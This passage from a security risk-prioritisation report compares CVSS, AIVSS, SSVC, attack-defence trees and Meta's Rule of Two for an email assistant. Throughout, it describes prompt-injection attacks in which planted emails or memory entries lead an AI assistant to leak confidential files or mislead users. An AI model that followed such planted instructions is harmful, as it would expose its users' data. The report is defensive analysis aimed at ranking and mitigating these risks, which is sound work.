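They would therefore use tests to fill the gap. Attacking a system on purpose shows how bad a failure could get, and testing it on ordinary tasks shows how often it fails. Such tests measure the company's current system rather than an industry average. This works well for mistakes without an attacker. If the assistant sends one message in 100,000 to the wrong person and handles 200,000 a year, the company can expect two errors. For prompt injection, a test gives only half of the answer:

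thefts per year = attempts per year × share that succeed

The assumed frequency of 0.05 would follow from 50 planted emails a year and a success rate of 0.1%. Tests can estimate the success rate but not the number of planted emails. The estimate will be too high if the testers know more than a real outside attacker would, and too low if they reuse old attacks.

Expert judgement can cover any event, including one that has never happened. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models how much AI helps attackers. It collects estimates from human experts and LLMs through the Delphi method, in which participants typically revise their answers after seeing those of others. It then combines the estimates in a network of linked probabilities. Its companion, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), includes instructions for an LLM estimator.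 The LLM is told the hardest test task that an attacker's AI can reliably solve, and estimates how often the attacker would then succeed at a particular step.

The wording of such questions can influence the answers. These instructions stress that an AI's errors make failure more likely, which may be true but could push estimates down. Krisper lists similar problems in humans, including anchoring on earlier numbers and avoiding the ends of a scale. Experts may also overrate the dangers they work on, as OWASP's voters perhaps did with prompt injection. Training with the wheel helps for quantities that people can look up afterwards, but nobody gets enough feedback on an event that happens once in 20 years to learn whether their estimates are good.

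### If the likelihood of injection is wrong by a factor of ten

A tenfold error in the frequency of theft is quite possible, since the company has no count of attempts and published success rates vary far more than that. The table changes only the number of planted emails and keeps the success rate at 0.1%:

| Planted emails per year | Thefts per year | Expected loss with single costs | Matrix score | Expected loss with ranges |
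|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005 | €4,000 (4th) | 4 (4th) | €11,000 (4th) |
| 50 | 0.05 | €40,000 (3rd) | 8 (4th) | €107,000 (1st) |
| 500 | 0.5 | €400,000 (1st) | 12 (joint 1st) | €1,070,000 (1st) |

With 500 emails, prompt injection has by far the largest expected loss, but the matrix ranks it equal to staff disclosure (€72,000) and compliance failure (€30,000).

Much smaller errors can also change the ranking. With single costs, prompt injection ranks first if thefts happen more often than once in 11 years, last if they happen less often than once in 27 years, and second or third in between. No expert can reliably tell those frequencies apart.

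The company can more easily estimate how many planted emails it receives, by searching three months of incoming mail for text that addresses an AI system. At a success rate of 0.1%, once in 11 years corresponds to 90 planted emails a year, or 42 if the company uses the ranges. If the search finds hundreds of such messages, prompt injection belongs first by either calculation. If it finds one, the frequency is probably too low for first place, unless the company's assistant is much easier to fool than a 0.1% success rate implies.

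## Do standard severity scores work for AI weaknesses?

Few companies know how often an attack will happen, so many security teams start from a published severity score, usually the 0-to-10 CVSS score. Public databases list these scores for known flaws, so using them costs almost nothing. But CVSS predates LLM applications and fits them imperfectly.

### How EchoLeak got two scores

EchoLeak, the flaw that allowed a single email to extract data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, has the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a database record of the flaw, gives two scores under CVSS version 3.1. Microsoft rated it 9.3, which is Critical, and NIST rated it 7.5, which is High. Each chose a value for eight inputs, which together form the flaw's "vector":

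| Input | What the assessor decides | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must get | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None | None |
| User interaction | Whether a victim must do something | None | None |
| Scope | Whether the harm spreads beyond the flawed component | **Changed** | **Unchanged** |
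| Confidentiality | How much data the attacker can read | High | High |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | **Low** | **None** |
| Availability | How much the attacker can disrupt | None | None |

Each value stands for a fixed number. The first four inputs give an exploitability sub-score of 3.887, the highest possible, because both bodies chose the worst value every time. The last three give an impact sub-score, which also depends on scope. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* adds the two sub-scores and, if the scope has changed, multiplies the sum by 1.08. The result is then rounded up to the next tenth:

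- NIST: 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.48, which becomes 7.5
- Microsoft: 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, which becomes 9.3

The scores differ only because Microsoft and NIST rated scope and integrity differently. If NIST had agreed with Microsoft on scope alone, its score would have been 8.6, and if it had agreed on integrity alone, 8.2, so the flaw is Critical only when both of Microsoft's ratings are used.

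The record includes no reason for either choice, and both are hard to make for an AI assistant. Copilot reads mail, files and chats that belong to other programs. The scope is unchanged if the assessor treats all of these as one system, but it changes if Copilot counts as a separate component, because the harm has then spread from one component to another. Similarly, an attacker who changes what the assistant does has arguably altered something, even if every file stays the same.

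Such disagreements are common for ordinary flaws too. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025), the two bodies agreed on 263 of 320 inputs (82.2%) for 40 flaws, so they disagreed more than once per flaw on average. There is also no independent way to tell who is right. NIST (2022) notes that CVSS has never had a "ground truth" to measure against, so its maintainers base the equations on expert opinion.

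### What CVSS misses in an AI system

Two later Copilot flaws have almost the same official description as EchoLeak, since both let an attacker use command injection to disclose information over a network. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists one with the same vector and score as EchoLeak, 9.3. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) lists the other at only 5.3, or Medium, because the attack is more complex, requires user action and doesn't change the scope. A company that repairs only flaws scoring 7 or more would skip this second flaw, even though Microsoft's separate severity label for it is Critical.

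Attack complexity is a particular problem because CVSS version 3.1 offers only two values for it, low and high. Two values may be enough for ordinary software flaws, since an exploit often works every time once the conditions are right. They are much too coarse for prompt injection, where an attacker might need to send one email or ten thousand before an attack succeeds.

CVSS also has no input for some kinds of harm. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which applies CVSS 3.1 to healthcare systems, finds no direct way to represent an attack that runs up computing costs or traps an agent in a loop. Its assessors had to approximate these attacks with the existing inputs, so quite different attacks received similar exploitability values.

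*LLM in the Middle* found the same problem when it scored LLM threats with both CVSS and OWASP's sixteen-factor method. Many threats tied, including most forms of jailbreak. OWASP's method usually gave the higher rating, and it rated six threats Critical, while CVSS rated none Critical.

### The study that started the debate

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (December 2024; published in *IEEE Access* in 2025), Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether existing scores can tell attacks on LLMs apart. They collected 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types: prompt injection, poisoning, evasion, model extraction, model inference, and jailbreaks with and without access to the model's internals. They scored each attack with four systems: CVSS; OWASP's method; DREAD, which rates five factors such as damage and reproducibility from 0 to 10; and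 SSVC, a decision tree that ends in an action.

Scoring 56 attacks by hand would have taken experts months, so GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI scored them. The researchers averaged the three LLMs' ratings for each factor and reviewed their reasoning.

For numerical factors, they measured the spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. For categories, they used entropy, which is zero when every attack gets the same value. Most factors barely varied:

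| System | Factor | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD | Damage | Below 10% in five of the seven attack types, 10.87% for model inference and 13.45% for evasion |
| DREAD | Reproducibility | Higher in some types, such as 17.64% for jailbreaks with access to the model's internals |
| OWASP | Size of the group of possible attackers | Below 9.2% in six of the seven types |
| CVSS | Attack vector | "Network" for 55 of the 56 attacks |
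| SSVC | Exploitation | "Proof of concept" for 53 of the 56 attacks |

Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing scores are inadequate for attacks on LLMs because they don't separate them well enough.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Low variation in the scores is a flaw only if the attacks differ, and nearly all of these attacks are alike in arriving over a network. Most of the figures also compare attacks of the same type, which we would expect to be similar. High variation wouldn't show that the scores are good either, since random scores would also vary widely.

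The factors also vary less than the final scores. The eight prompt injection attacks received CVSS scores from 5.9 (Medium) to 9.3 (Critical), with a coefficient of variation of about 15%. This separation is useful if it is correct.

### Can LLMs do the scoring?

Using LLMs as raters could have produced some of the low variation. GPT-4o gave two attacks identical scores and changed them only after the researchers asked for distinct ones. Llama gave identical DREAD scores to three attacks. Averaging the models' scores narrows the differences further. If one model rates two attacks 3 and 9 while the other two models rate both attacks 6, the averages are 5 and 7, so a six-point gap shrinks to two.

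The researchers checked their method on nine older flaws that already had official scores. The LLMs matched 66 of 68 CVSS inputs but only 27 of 36 SSVC inputs. The CVSS result may overstate how well the models would score new attacks, which have no published scores, because the official scores for the older flaws had been public for years and the models could have seen them in training.

Human review caught some errors. Llama, for example, counted the attacker's own typing as user interaction, which in CVSS means action by somebody else. But the review missed others. In the 2024 version, three of the eight scores for jailbreaks without access to the model's internals don't match their own vectors. Two listed as 7.2 should be 5.8, and one listed as 5.4 should be 3.7. These errors don't affect the variation figures, which use the separate inputs, but they show that the review was not thorough.

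*Narratives Mislead* (2026) compared LLM ratings with 240 CVSS vectors that software vendors had validated, and found that the models tend to err in consistent directions. Averaging ratings from several models cancels random errors but not errors the models share. Automated scoring is still tempting because the workload is large and growing. *From Description to Score* (2025) notes that the US vulnerability database published 40,009 flaws in 2024, over 38% more than the year before. A sensible compromise is to let an LLM draft the vector and have a person check each input.

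### AIVSS: adding the agent to the score

Version 0.8 of OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), dated March 2026, keeps CVSS and adds points for what an agent can do. OWASP reasons that the same flaw does more damage in a system that can plan, use tools and remember. In its example, SQL injection is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

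The calculation starts from a CVSS version 4.0 score, so it can't use EchoLeak's scores, which follow version 3.1 and have different inputs. Version 4.0 replaces scope with separate ratings for harm to the flawed system and harm to other systems, which should make disagreements like the one over EchoLeak easier to see.

The assessor then rates ten factors as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full) and adds them up. The equation is:

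uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first bracket is the gap between the CVSS score and the maximum score, and the agent's abilities fill part of that gap. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong, tested ones.

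As a worked example, take a weakness that OWASP scores at 2.1 in CVSS, in which an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. Suppose it affects two versions of the email assistant. One can only read mail and answer questions. The other can send messages without asking, use many company systems and act as any employee. The ratings are assumptions based on OWASP's definitions:

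| Factor | Read-only assistant | Agent with broad permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without human approval | 0 | 1 |
| Power of its tools | 0 | 1 |
| Everyday language controls its actions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Uses information about its surroundings | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unpredictable behaviour | 0.5 | 1 |
| Decisions are hard to trace | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Memory | 0.5 | 1 |
| Can change identity or role | 0 | 1 |
| Works with other agents | 0 | 0.5 |
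| Can modify itself | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **2.5** | **8** |

With a working demonstration and no safeguards, the scores are:

- Read-only assistant: 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.25 × 0.97 = 4.0, which is Medium
- Agent with broad permissions: 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 8.2, which is High

CVSS alone would rate both Low. The difference supports OWASP's advice to restrict the agent, instead of trying to patch the flaw, when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score. This is probably the most useful part of AIVSS, because the factor table shows an engineer which permissions to remove.

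The example is somewhat artificial, however, because the CVSS score should also rise when the assistant gains powerful tools. OWASP tells assessors to count harm to every system the agent can reach through its tools, so the tools count once in the CVSS score and again in the factors. In OWASP's example of an agent that an attacker turns against internal systems, the CVSS score is already 9.4, and the ten factors add only 0.5.

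### Adding up categories

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores, like the levels in a risk matrix, only rank weaknesses. It tells users not to average scores and to treat scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equal. This advice is sound, but AIVSS itself does arithmetic on categories to produce the scores, which Krisper warns against.

Adding the factors treats them as equally important and interchangeable. Suppose one assistant gets full marks for acting without approval and for powerful tools, and zero for everything else, for a sum of 2. A second assistant has no tools and can't act alone, but gets half marks for language, surroundings, traceability and memory, which also add up to 2. If both have the same CVSS score, their AIVSS scores are identical, although only the first can send a confidential file to a stranger.

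OWASP also says that a small difference in scores, such as 6.8 against 7.2, is still meaningful when the scores fall in different bands. But if the decimals are too imprecise to separate 9.4 from 9.7, they can't reliably separate 6.8 from 7.2 either. For example, if another assessor rated the read-only assistant's memory 0 instead of 0.5, the assistant's score would fall from 4.0 to 3.6 and its band from Medium to Low.

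The bands also separate weaknesses less well than CVSS does. OWASP works through ten examples, one for each of its main agent risks:

| Band | Examples under CVSS | Examples under AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 7 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 |

A security team that follows OWASP's advice would have to treat seven of the ten as equally urgent. OWASP says AIVSS can greatly change the order CVSS gives, but in these examples it reverses only one pair, both of which are Critical. The order could change more among a real company's systems, where the agents differ more than in OWASP's examples.

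In the examples, missing or incorrect logs score 8.3 and the gradual prompt injection scores 7.1. PurpleSec would class the logging problem as lack of auditability and put it in the middle tier. Under OWASP's rule, both are High and rank equally, so the scores don't support addressing one now and the other later. Another example that starts with injected instructions scores 9.9 because that agent can infect internal systems. Prompt injection has no single severity, since most of the score comes from what the hijacked system can do.

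### Has anyone tested the factors?

The case for the ten factors is mainly theoretical. OWASP received over 1,000 public comments on the previous version, but these are opinions rather than data on losses. OWASP calls the 0.67 limit on mitigation "provisional" and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their safeguards work.

Some choices already look doubtful. The threat multiplier is 0.97 for a laboratory demonstration and 1 for a real wave of attacks, so it hardly distinguishes between them. OWASP defends this by saying that anyone can reuse an attack written in ordinary language, but attackers often need many attempts, and several demonstrated attacks have no known victims. The factor for unpredictable behaviour always raises the score, although an attack that works once in 1,000 attempts is less dangerous than one that works every time. Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest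 including success rates in future scores, which would fix this.

OWASP also calls the CVSS score a floor, but the mitigation factor multiplies the whole sum, including the CVSS score. Strong safeguards would reduce OWASP's 9.9 example to 6.6, below its CVSS score of 9.4. A lower score is reasonable for a well-protected system, so the mistake is calling the CVSS score a "floor".

*SkillVetBench* (2026) offers a limited comparison between CVSS and another agent-specific score. For the add-on agent "skills" it examined, CVSS scores averaged 3.57 for prompt injection and only 1.84 for data exposure. It argues that CVSS underrates data exposure because it doesn't capture leaks that can come from the instructions a skill gives an agent. That is plausible, but the paper's own ratings separate the risks even less. One of them ranges only from 2.00 to 2.19, on a scale of 0 to 3, across all seven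 categories of malicious skill, so low variation in CVSS scores isn't a reason to prefer the replacement.

A company could test the factors without waiting for losses. It could build several copies of its assistant, give each a different set of tools and memory, and send all of them the same 1,000 hostile emails. If the power to send mail multiplied the damage by ten and long-term memory made no difference, the two factors should not have equal weight.

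### Scoring the whole deployment

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, propose to score a system in use instead of a single flaw. They argue that a jailbreak that often works on an isolated chatbot may matter less than a prompt injection that rarely works on an agent with access to private documents and email. They write risk as:

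R = f(E, F, I, D, O)

E is exposure, or how many users, documents, tools and outside channels can reach the system. F is feasibility, or how much knowledge, access and money an attacker needs and whether the attack can be repeated. I is impact, including legal and reputational harm. D is the maturity of the defences, and O is observability, or whether the company can later reconstruct what happened.

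These five terms separate the email assistant from the stand-alone archive computer much better than CVSS does, because the two differ most in exposure.

The weakness of the proposal is that Hashemi Natanzi and Tang don't say how *f* combines the terms or how much each one counts, so the equation works only as a checklist. Two assessors could agree on all five terms and still rank two systems differently. The proposal's table of typical deployments also gives little help with ranking, because five of its seven entries are rated high priority. The only one rated plain medium is a public chatbot without tools.

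The table is more useful for deciding what to do. For an agent that handles email, calendars and web pages, the first controls are limiting its tools, requiring human confirmation, treating outside content as untrusted and logging its actions. The company with the email assistant could start on all four without calculating anything.

### Severity and priority for one flaw

EchoLeak shows that severity and priority can differ widely. GCVE still listed it at 9.3 in November 2026, although Microsoft had long since fixed it for every customer. EchoLeak is therefore zero priority for a company planning its work in December 2026.

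CVSS allows adjustments for time, but they are small. Accounting for the official fix and the lack of proven attack code lowers a 9.3 with EchoLeak's vector to 8.1, which is still High. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* explains that the base score describes features of a flaw that stay constant over time and assumes a reasonable worst case across the places where people use the software. A company can also adjust the score for its own circumstances, but a published base score does not include that adjustment.

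A severity score also doesn't measure the likelihood of an attack. EPSS, a separate system, estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It gave EchoLeak 7.2% in November 2026, while STAR Labs lists 0.5% for the Copilot flaw with the same vector and 9.3 severity score. The two estimates may date from different months, but they differ fourteenfold for equally severe flaws. EPSS also has limits, since 7.2% is a strange estimate for a flaw that Microsoft had removed 18 months earlier.

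All these scores also leave out how much work a fix takes, so a company can't use them to put an afternoon's repair ahead of a six-month one. Some of a company's most pressing problems will never appear in a vulnerability database. For example, salespeople who paste contracts into personal chatbot accounts aren't exploiting a flaw in any program, so there is nothing for CVSS to score.

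## How do organisations decide what to do first?

An organisation with an accurate severity score for a flaw must still decide what to do about it and how soon. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a few multiple-choice questions instead of a score, and each combination of answers leads to an action.

### SSVC's questions and actions

SSVC has several decision trees for different users. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, publishes one for organisations that run other people's software. The tree in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* has four questions:

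1. *Are attackers exploiting the flaw?* The answer is "active" if credible reports describe real attacks, "public proof of concept" if a method of attack is well known, and "none" otherwise.
2. *How exposed is the system?* Exposure is "small" for a local program or a tightly controlled network, "controlled" if some restrictions apply, and "open" if anyone on the internet can reach it.
3. *Can attackers automate the attack?* The answer is "yes" only if they can reliably automate every step from finding a target to breaking in.
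4. *How bad is the human impact?* This combines danger to people with damage to the organisation's essential work, on a scale from low to very high.

The answers lead to one of four actions. "Defer" means doing nothing for now, and "scheduled" means fixing the flaw during regular maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means fixing it at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary. "Immediate" means putting everyone on the fix and pausing normal operations if necessary.

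Of the 72 possible combinations of answers to the SSVC questions, 42 lead to "scheduled", 20 to "out-of-cycle", 7 to "defer" and only 3 to "immediate". All three require real attacks on a system that anyone can reach, so "immediate" covers far fewer cases in SSVC than in PurpleSec.

SSVC does no arithmetic on categories, which avoids one problem with risk matrices and AIVSS. But somebody still had to choose an action for each combination of categories. CERT/CC lets organisations change these choices to suit their risk appetite, so two careful companies may treat the same flaw differently.

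### The email assistant in two trees

Suppose the company applies CERT/CC's decision tree to its main weakness, which is that a planted email can make the assistant send out confidential files. The first answer is "public proof of concept", because researchers have published working attacks on similar assistants. Exposure is "open", the value CERT/CC gives for email servers. Whether the attack can be automated is debatable, because anyone can automate sending emails but most attempts fail against the best models. Human impact is low if the company can keep working after a theft.

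The result is "scheduled" whether or not the company judges that attackers could automate the attack. If credible reports of real attacks appeared, the result would rise to "out-of-cycle", but only if attackers could automate those attacks.

A safeguard can also change an answer. When blocking outgoing mail reduces the exposure from "open" to "controlled", the action drops to "defer" if attackers cannot automate the attack, but stays at "scheduled" if they can.

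A newer tree has deadlines instead of general actions. In June CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and let them postpone the rest. The matching tree, in CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, has four questions with two answers each: whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether untrusted outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether the flaw gives them partial or total control.

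The assistant's weakness will probably never be on CISA's list, because the list covers catalogued flaws in products and not a company's choice of permissions. Outsiders can reach the assistant by email. The deadline then depends on the other two answers:

| | Partial control or disclosure | Total control or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can't automate the attack | 60 days | 14 days |
| Attackers can automate the attack | 14 days | 3 days |

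Two judgements therefore move the deadline from 60 days to three days. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, settles one of them by telling providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless evidence shows otherwise. That assumption is sensible for prompt injection, because attackers can send another email with almost no effort.

CISA (2022) counts a small chance of total control as "partial" only if the attacker can't reasonably make enough attempts to succeed. A low success rate therefore doesn't justify a "partial" rating when strangers can send thousands of emails. The company could justify that rating by limiting what the assistant can read, which would give it 14 days.

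By contrast, the fix for the stand-alone archive computer can wait until the next major upgrade. Its flaw gives an attacker total control, but outsiders can't reach the computer or automate an attack on it. This result agrees with the expected losses in the first example.

Neither tree includes the difficulty of a fix. CISA advises organisations to record it, but it doesn't change the priority. The company can block the assistant's outgoing mail in an afternoon, so it should do that now and ignore the longer deadlines.

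These trees also assume that a supplier will provide a patch, but no patch removes prompt injection. OWASP is working on an SSVC tree for AI agents that would turn AIVSS's severity bands into decisions, though AIVSS version 0.8 does not use one. A draft table from CERT/CC includes an "Agentic Impact Level", whose highest value is for threats to public safety, critical infrastructure or an organisation's survival. Such a tree could help distinguish between weaknesses that AIVSS puts in the same band.

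### Comparing controls along a whole attack

SSVC shows how soon to act, but not which safeguard to choose. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, published in March 2026, compares safeguards for a model of a hospital assistant that answers questions from patients and staff, reads health records and calls outside tools.

The researchers drew an attack-defence tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with treatment, stealing health records, and cutting off access to them. The goal is at the root, the ways of achieving it are the branches, and possible defences are attached to the steps they would obstruct. Each attack path starts with a way in, such as a stolen login, followed by the attack itself, such as a prompt injection.

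Each step gets a CVSS exploitability score, which is 3.89 for the easiest attacks. If an attacker has several ways in, the easiest one counts. The attacker must then complete both stages, so the harder stage sets the score for the path:

path score = the lower of (easiest way in, attack step)

An attacker has five possible entry points for prompt injection, with scores from 2.07 to 3.89. The easiest, taking over a user's computer, has the highest score. The injection itself also scores 3.89, so the full path scores 3.89.

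The researchers then applied four sets of defences to this path and to attacks on the orchestrator, the software that arranges the LLM's tasks and tool calls. They rated the cost of each defence from 1 (a small settings change) to 4 (an organisation-wide programme).

| Defences | Prompt injection | Cost levels | Attack on the orchestrator | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | – | 3.89 | – |
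| Protect only the main ways in | 2.84 | 3 | 2.84 | 2–4 |
| Protect every way in | 1.62 | 2–3 | 1.62 | 3–4 |
| Obstruct only the attack step | 2.22 | 1–3 | 1.62 | 2–4 |
| Protect every way in and obstruct the attack step | 1.62 | 2–4 | 1.62 | 3–4 |

Protecting only one entry point achieves little, because attackers switch to the next easiest one. Once the company has protected every entry point, extra defences at the attack step don't lower the score further. For prompt injection, the extra defence was human approval of high-impact actions, which had a cost level of 4.

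Weak authentication appears in the trees for all three goals, so better login checks affect the most paths, although the study doesn't count how many paths each control blocks. These checks often aren't enough by themselves. On all seven paths for cutting off access, attackers could instead use inputs without a rate limit, which are just as easy to exploit.

The hospital's best defences would hardly help the email assistant. In the model, an attacker must first take over an account, computer or connection, or already be a user. A stranger with an email address needs none of these, so the way in always scores 3.89 and only the attack step matters. By the study's formulas, measures such as cleaning up and marking the text would lower the path's score to 2.22. Adding human approval would lower it to 1.62, so that step would be worth having here even though it made no difference to the hospital's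 score.

These numbers come from a model, not a field trial. The researchers assumed, for instance, that cleaning up and marking text raises the difficulty of an attack from "low" to "high", although adaptive attackers have beaten many such defences in tests. The score measures only the attacker's effort, so logging doesn't change it, even though logs can help a company stop a theft early. Before any defences were added, 13 of the 15 paths had the same overall severity of 7.5, so the model is better at comparing defences than at ranking risks.

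### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quicker test that needs no scores. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. Under the rule, a person should supervise any agent that needs all three properties, for example by approving its actions (Blockchain.News, *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*). The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property is broader because it covers deleting a file as well as leaking one.

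Meta's example is an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches the inbox and sends replies, so it has all three properties. The company could satisfy the rule by splitting its assistant in two. One version would read customers' mail and internal documents but only show drafts to the employee. The other could send messages but would never read outside text.

Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, calls the rule a good start but objects that it limits what agents can do. It adds that asking for human approval shifts the burden to users, "which we know fails".

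An agent can also follow the rule and still be unsafe. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram as labelling the overlap of any two properties "Safe", but planted text can still make an assistant with only the first two properties mislead its user. Counting properties per session can also miss a delayed attack, such as one that uses the instructions ZombieAgent left in ChatGPT's memory. A company should therefore treat an agent's memory as untrustworthy input if outside text can get into it.

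An agent that fails the test needs a redesign or close supervision, but one that passes still needs the other safeguards.

### An order for a new system

For a new system, the evidence supports taking these steps in roughly this order: decide whether to deploy it at all, cut its permissions, limit what data can leave, require approval for consequential actions, log what it does, and filter its input. The steps a company can rely on most come first. Later steps can still start on the first day if they are cheap.

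The first decision is whether to deploy, because no later step removes the risk completely and a feature is easiest to drop before anyone depends on it. If the assistant saves each of the company's 400 employees an hour a month, and an hour costs €40, it is worth €192,000 a year. The expected loss from data theft, before any controls, is €107,000. That favours deploying the assistant, but the company should make the same comparison for each feature. If automatic replies to customers bring a tenth of the benefit and most of the risk, the company should leave them out.

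Cutting agents' permissions comes next because it limits the damage whatever the cause. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent may take. For example, an assistant's need to read an employee's calendar doesn't justify letting it open the personnel files the employee can see.

Limits on outgoing data also work when an attack has manipulated the LLM. They rank below permissions because they prevent only leaks, and because a company can easily overlook a channel through which data can leave.

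Approval is for risky actions the assistant has to be able to take. It comes after the limits because people have little attention to spare. If the assistant sends 200,000 messages a year, approving every one at ten seconds each would take staff about 556 hours. Approving only the 5% that go to new outside addresses would take about 28 hours. The person approving should see the recipient and the attachments, not just a summary written by the assistant.

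Logging ranks fifth because it prevents nothing by itself. The company should still switch it on at the start, because it shows whether the other steps are working.

Input filters come last because persistent attackers get past them, as Anthropic's coding test showed. If the supplier includes a filter, the company should turn it on at once, but having a filter doesn't justify giving the assistant more permissions. The hospital study would support moving cheap measures like these up the list, but it assumes that they work.

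No study has compared companies that took these steps in different orders. The case for this order rests on tests of individual measures and on how the systems work.

### What the limits cost

The first four steps all make the assistant less useful to users. For example, the company bought it partly to answer customers, and it answers more slowly when it has to wait for approval.

The limits could also make security worse if frustrated employees go back to their personal chatbots. The earlier ranges put the average cost of a staff disclosure at €15,000. If the controls on the assistant prevent €96,000 a year in theft losses, seven extra disclosures a year would cancel the benefit. The company now expects six a year, so the number would have to more than double. That seems unlikely, but the company should check whether the use of unapproved tools rises after it restricts the official one.

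Tired reviewers are a more serious problem, because approval can stop working without anyone noticing. The company can check for this by occasionally adding a harmless fake request to the queue, such as one to send a dummy file to an unknown address. If employees approve most of the fakes, the company should stop letting the assistant take that kind of action.

### A plan for the company

The next table gives a plan for the company's four scored risks, starting on Monday 7 December 2026. It uses the expected losses calculated from ranges. The controls are assumed to cut thefts by 90%, staff disclosures and compliance failures by half, and discrimination claims by two-thirds.

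| Risk | Control | Decision somebody must make | Owner | Deadline | Expected annual loss before | Accepted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection with data theft | Block mail to outsiders unless the employee approves it; turn off web browsing; close folders the assistant doesn't need | Whether slower replies to customers are acceptable | Head of IT | 11 December | €107,000 | €11,000 |
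| Compliance failure | Tell customers when AI answers them; list every use of AI | Who approves new uses | Company lawyer | 18 December | €37,000 | €19,000 |
| Staff disclosure | Provide an approved chatbot; restrict access to client files | Which data staff may enter | Sales director | 31 January | €90,000 | €45,000 |
| Biased screening tool | Have a person review every rejection now; test the results by group | What gap between groups is acceptable, and what to do about a larger one | Head of personnel | 31 March | €56,000 | €19,000 |

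The total expected loss falls from €290,000 to €94,000 a year. The order of deadlines differs from the order of losses because the jobs take different amounts of work. If the theft controls take two days, they remove €48,000 of expected annual loss per day of work. Work on compliance removes €6,000 per day over three days, work on staff disclosure removes €3,000 per day over 15 days, and work on the screening tool removes just under €2,000 per day over 20 days. Compliance has the smallest loss but comes second because it is quick to treat. The four owners can work at the same time, so the order matters most where they need the same engineer.

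All four entries need both a control and a governance decision, but the decision doesn't always have to come first. The head of IT can block outgoing mail before settling the argument with the sales director, because the block is easy to undo. But a bias test changes nothing until someone decides what to do about the result.

The managing director should sign to accept the remaining risk, but describing that risk as €11,000 a year is misleading. The company will probably lose nothing to theft in most years. But if thefts become ten times rarer, it will still have about a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a theft that costs more than €5 million. The director needs to accept that chance too, or pay for further controls or insurance.

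OWASP recommends a more elaborate arrangement, with a governance board of about seven senior roles and a separate committee that rates each agent as high, moderate or low risk before release. That is too much for a company with 400 employees and one assistant, where the head of IT and the managing director could classify a new agent in half an hour. The useful part is the rule that a high-risk agent can't go live without further testing and approval.

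### Priorities in other companies

A company that only uses bought AI tools controls who uses them and what they can read, but it can't retrain the model or inspect the supplier's servers. It should first find out which tools staff already use, then offer an approved alternative and restrict that tool's access to files. Next, it should check which of the supplier's protections customers have to switch on themselves.

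Anyone can type instructions into a customer-facing agent, so its owner should assume that some customers will try to misuse it. The most important control is ordinary software that restricts each conversation to that customer's records, whatever the LLM requests. Limits on use come next, because all seven paths to cutting off access in the hospital model could start from inputs without a rate limit. The owner should also have the agent check prices and promises against a reliable source before stating them.

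Companies that train their own models must also protect the training process. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* describes attackers who tamper with a model by corrupting its training data or replacing its files, and who can extract private data that the model has memorised. Companies should remove confidential data before training, because removing it from a finished model is much harder. They should also restrict who can change the data and the model files, and verify that the model they run is the one they trained. If the model runs an email assistant, all the earlier steps apply too.

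### When to rank the risks again

OWASP recommends reassessing a system after any major change, such as a new tool, model, memory store or outside connection, and when new regulatory guidance or new kinds of attack appear. It also warns that individually harmless parts can be risky in combination, so the company should reassess the whole system, not just the new part.

Safeguards can disappear too. CERT/CC notes that a firewall rule protects a system only until someone changes the rule, and that updating or reverting to older software can bring back a flaw.

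For this company, any of the following should trigger a new ranking without waiting for the quarterly review:

- The assistant gets a new tool or access to a new folder, or the supplier replaces its model.
- Someone relaxes the rule on outgoing mail, even temporarily.
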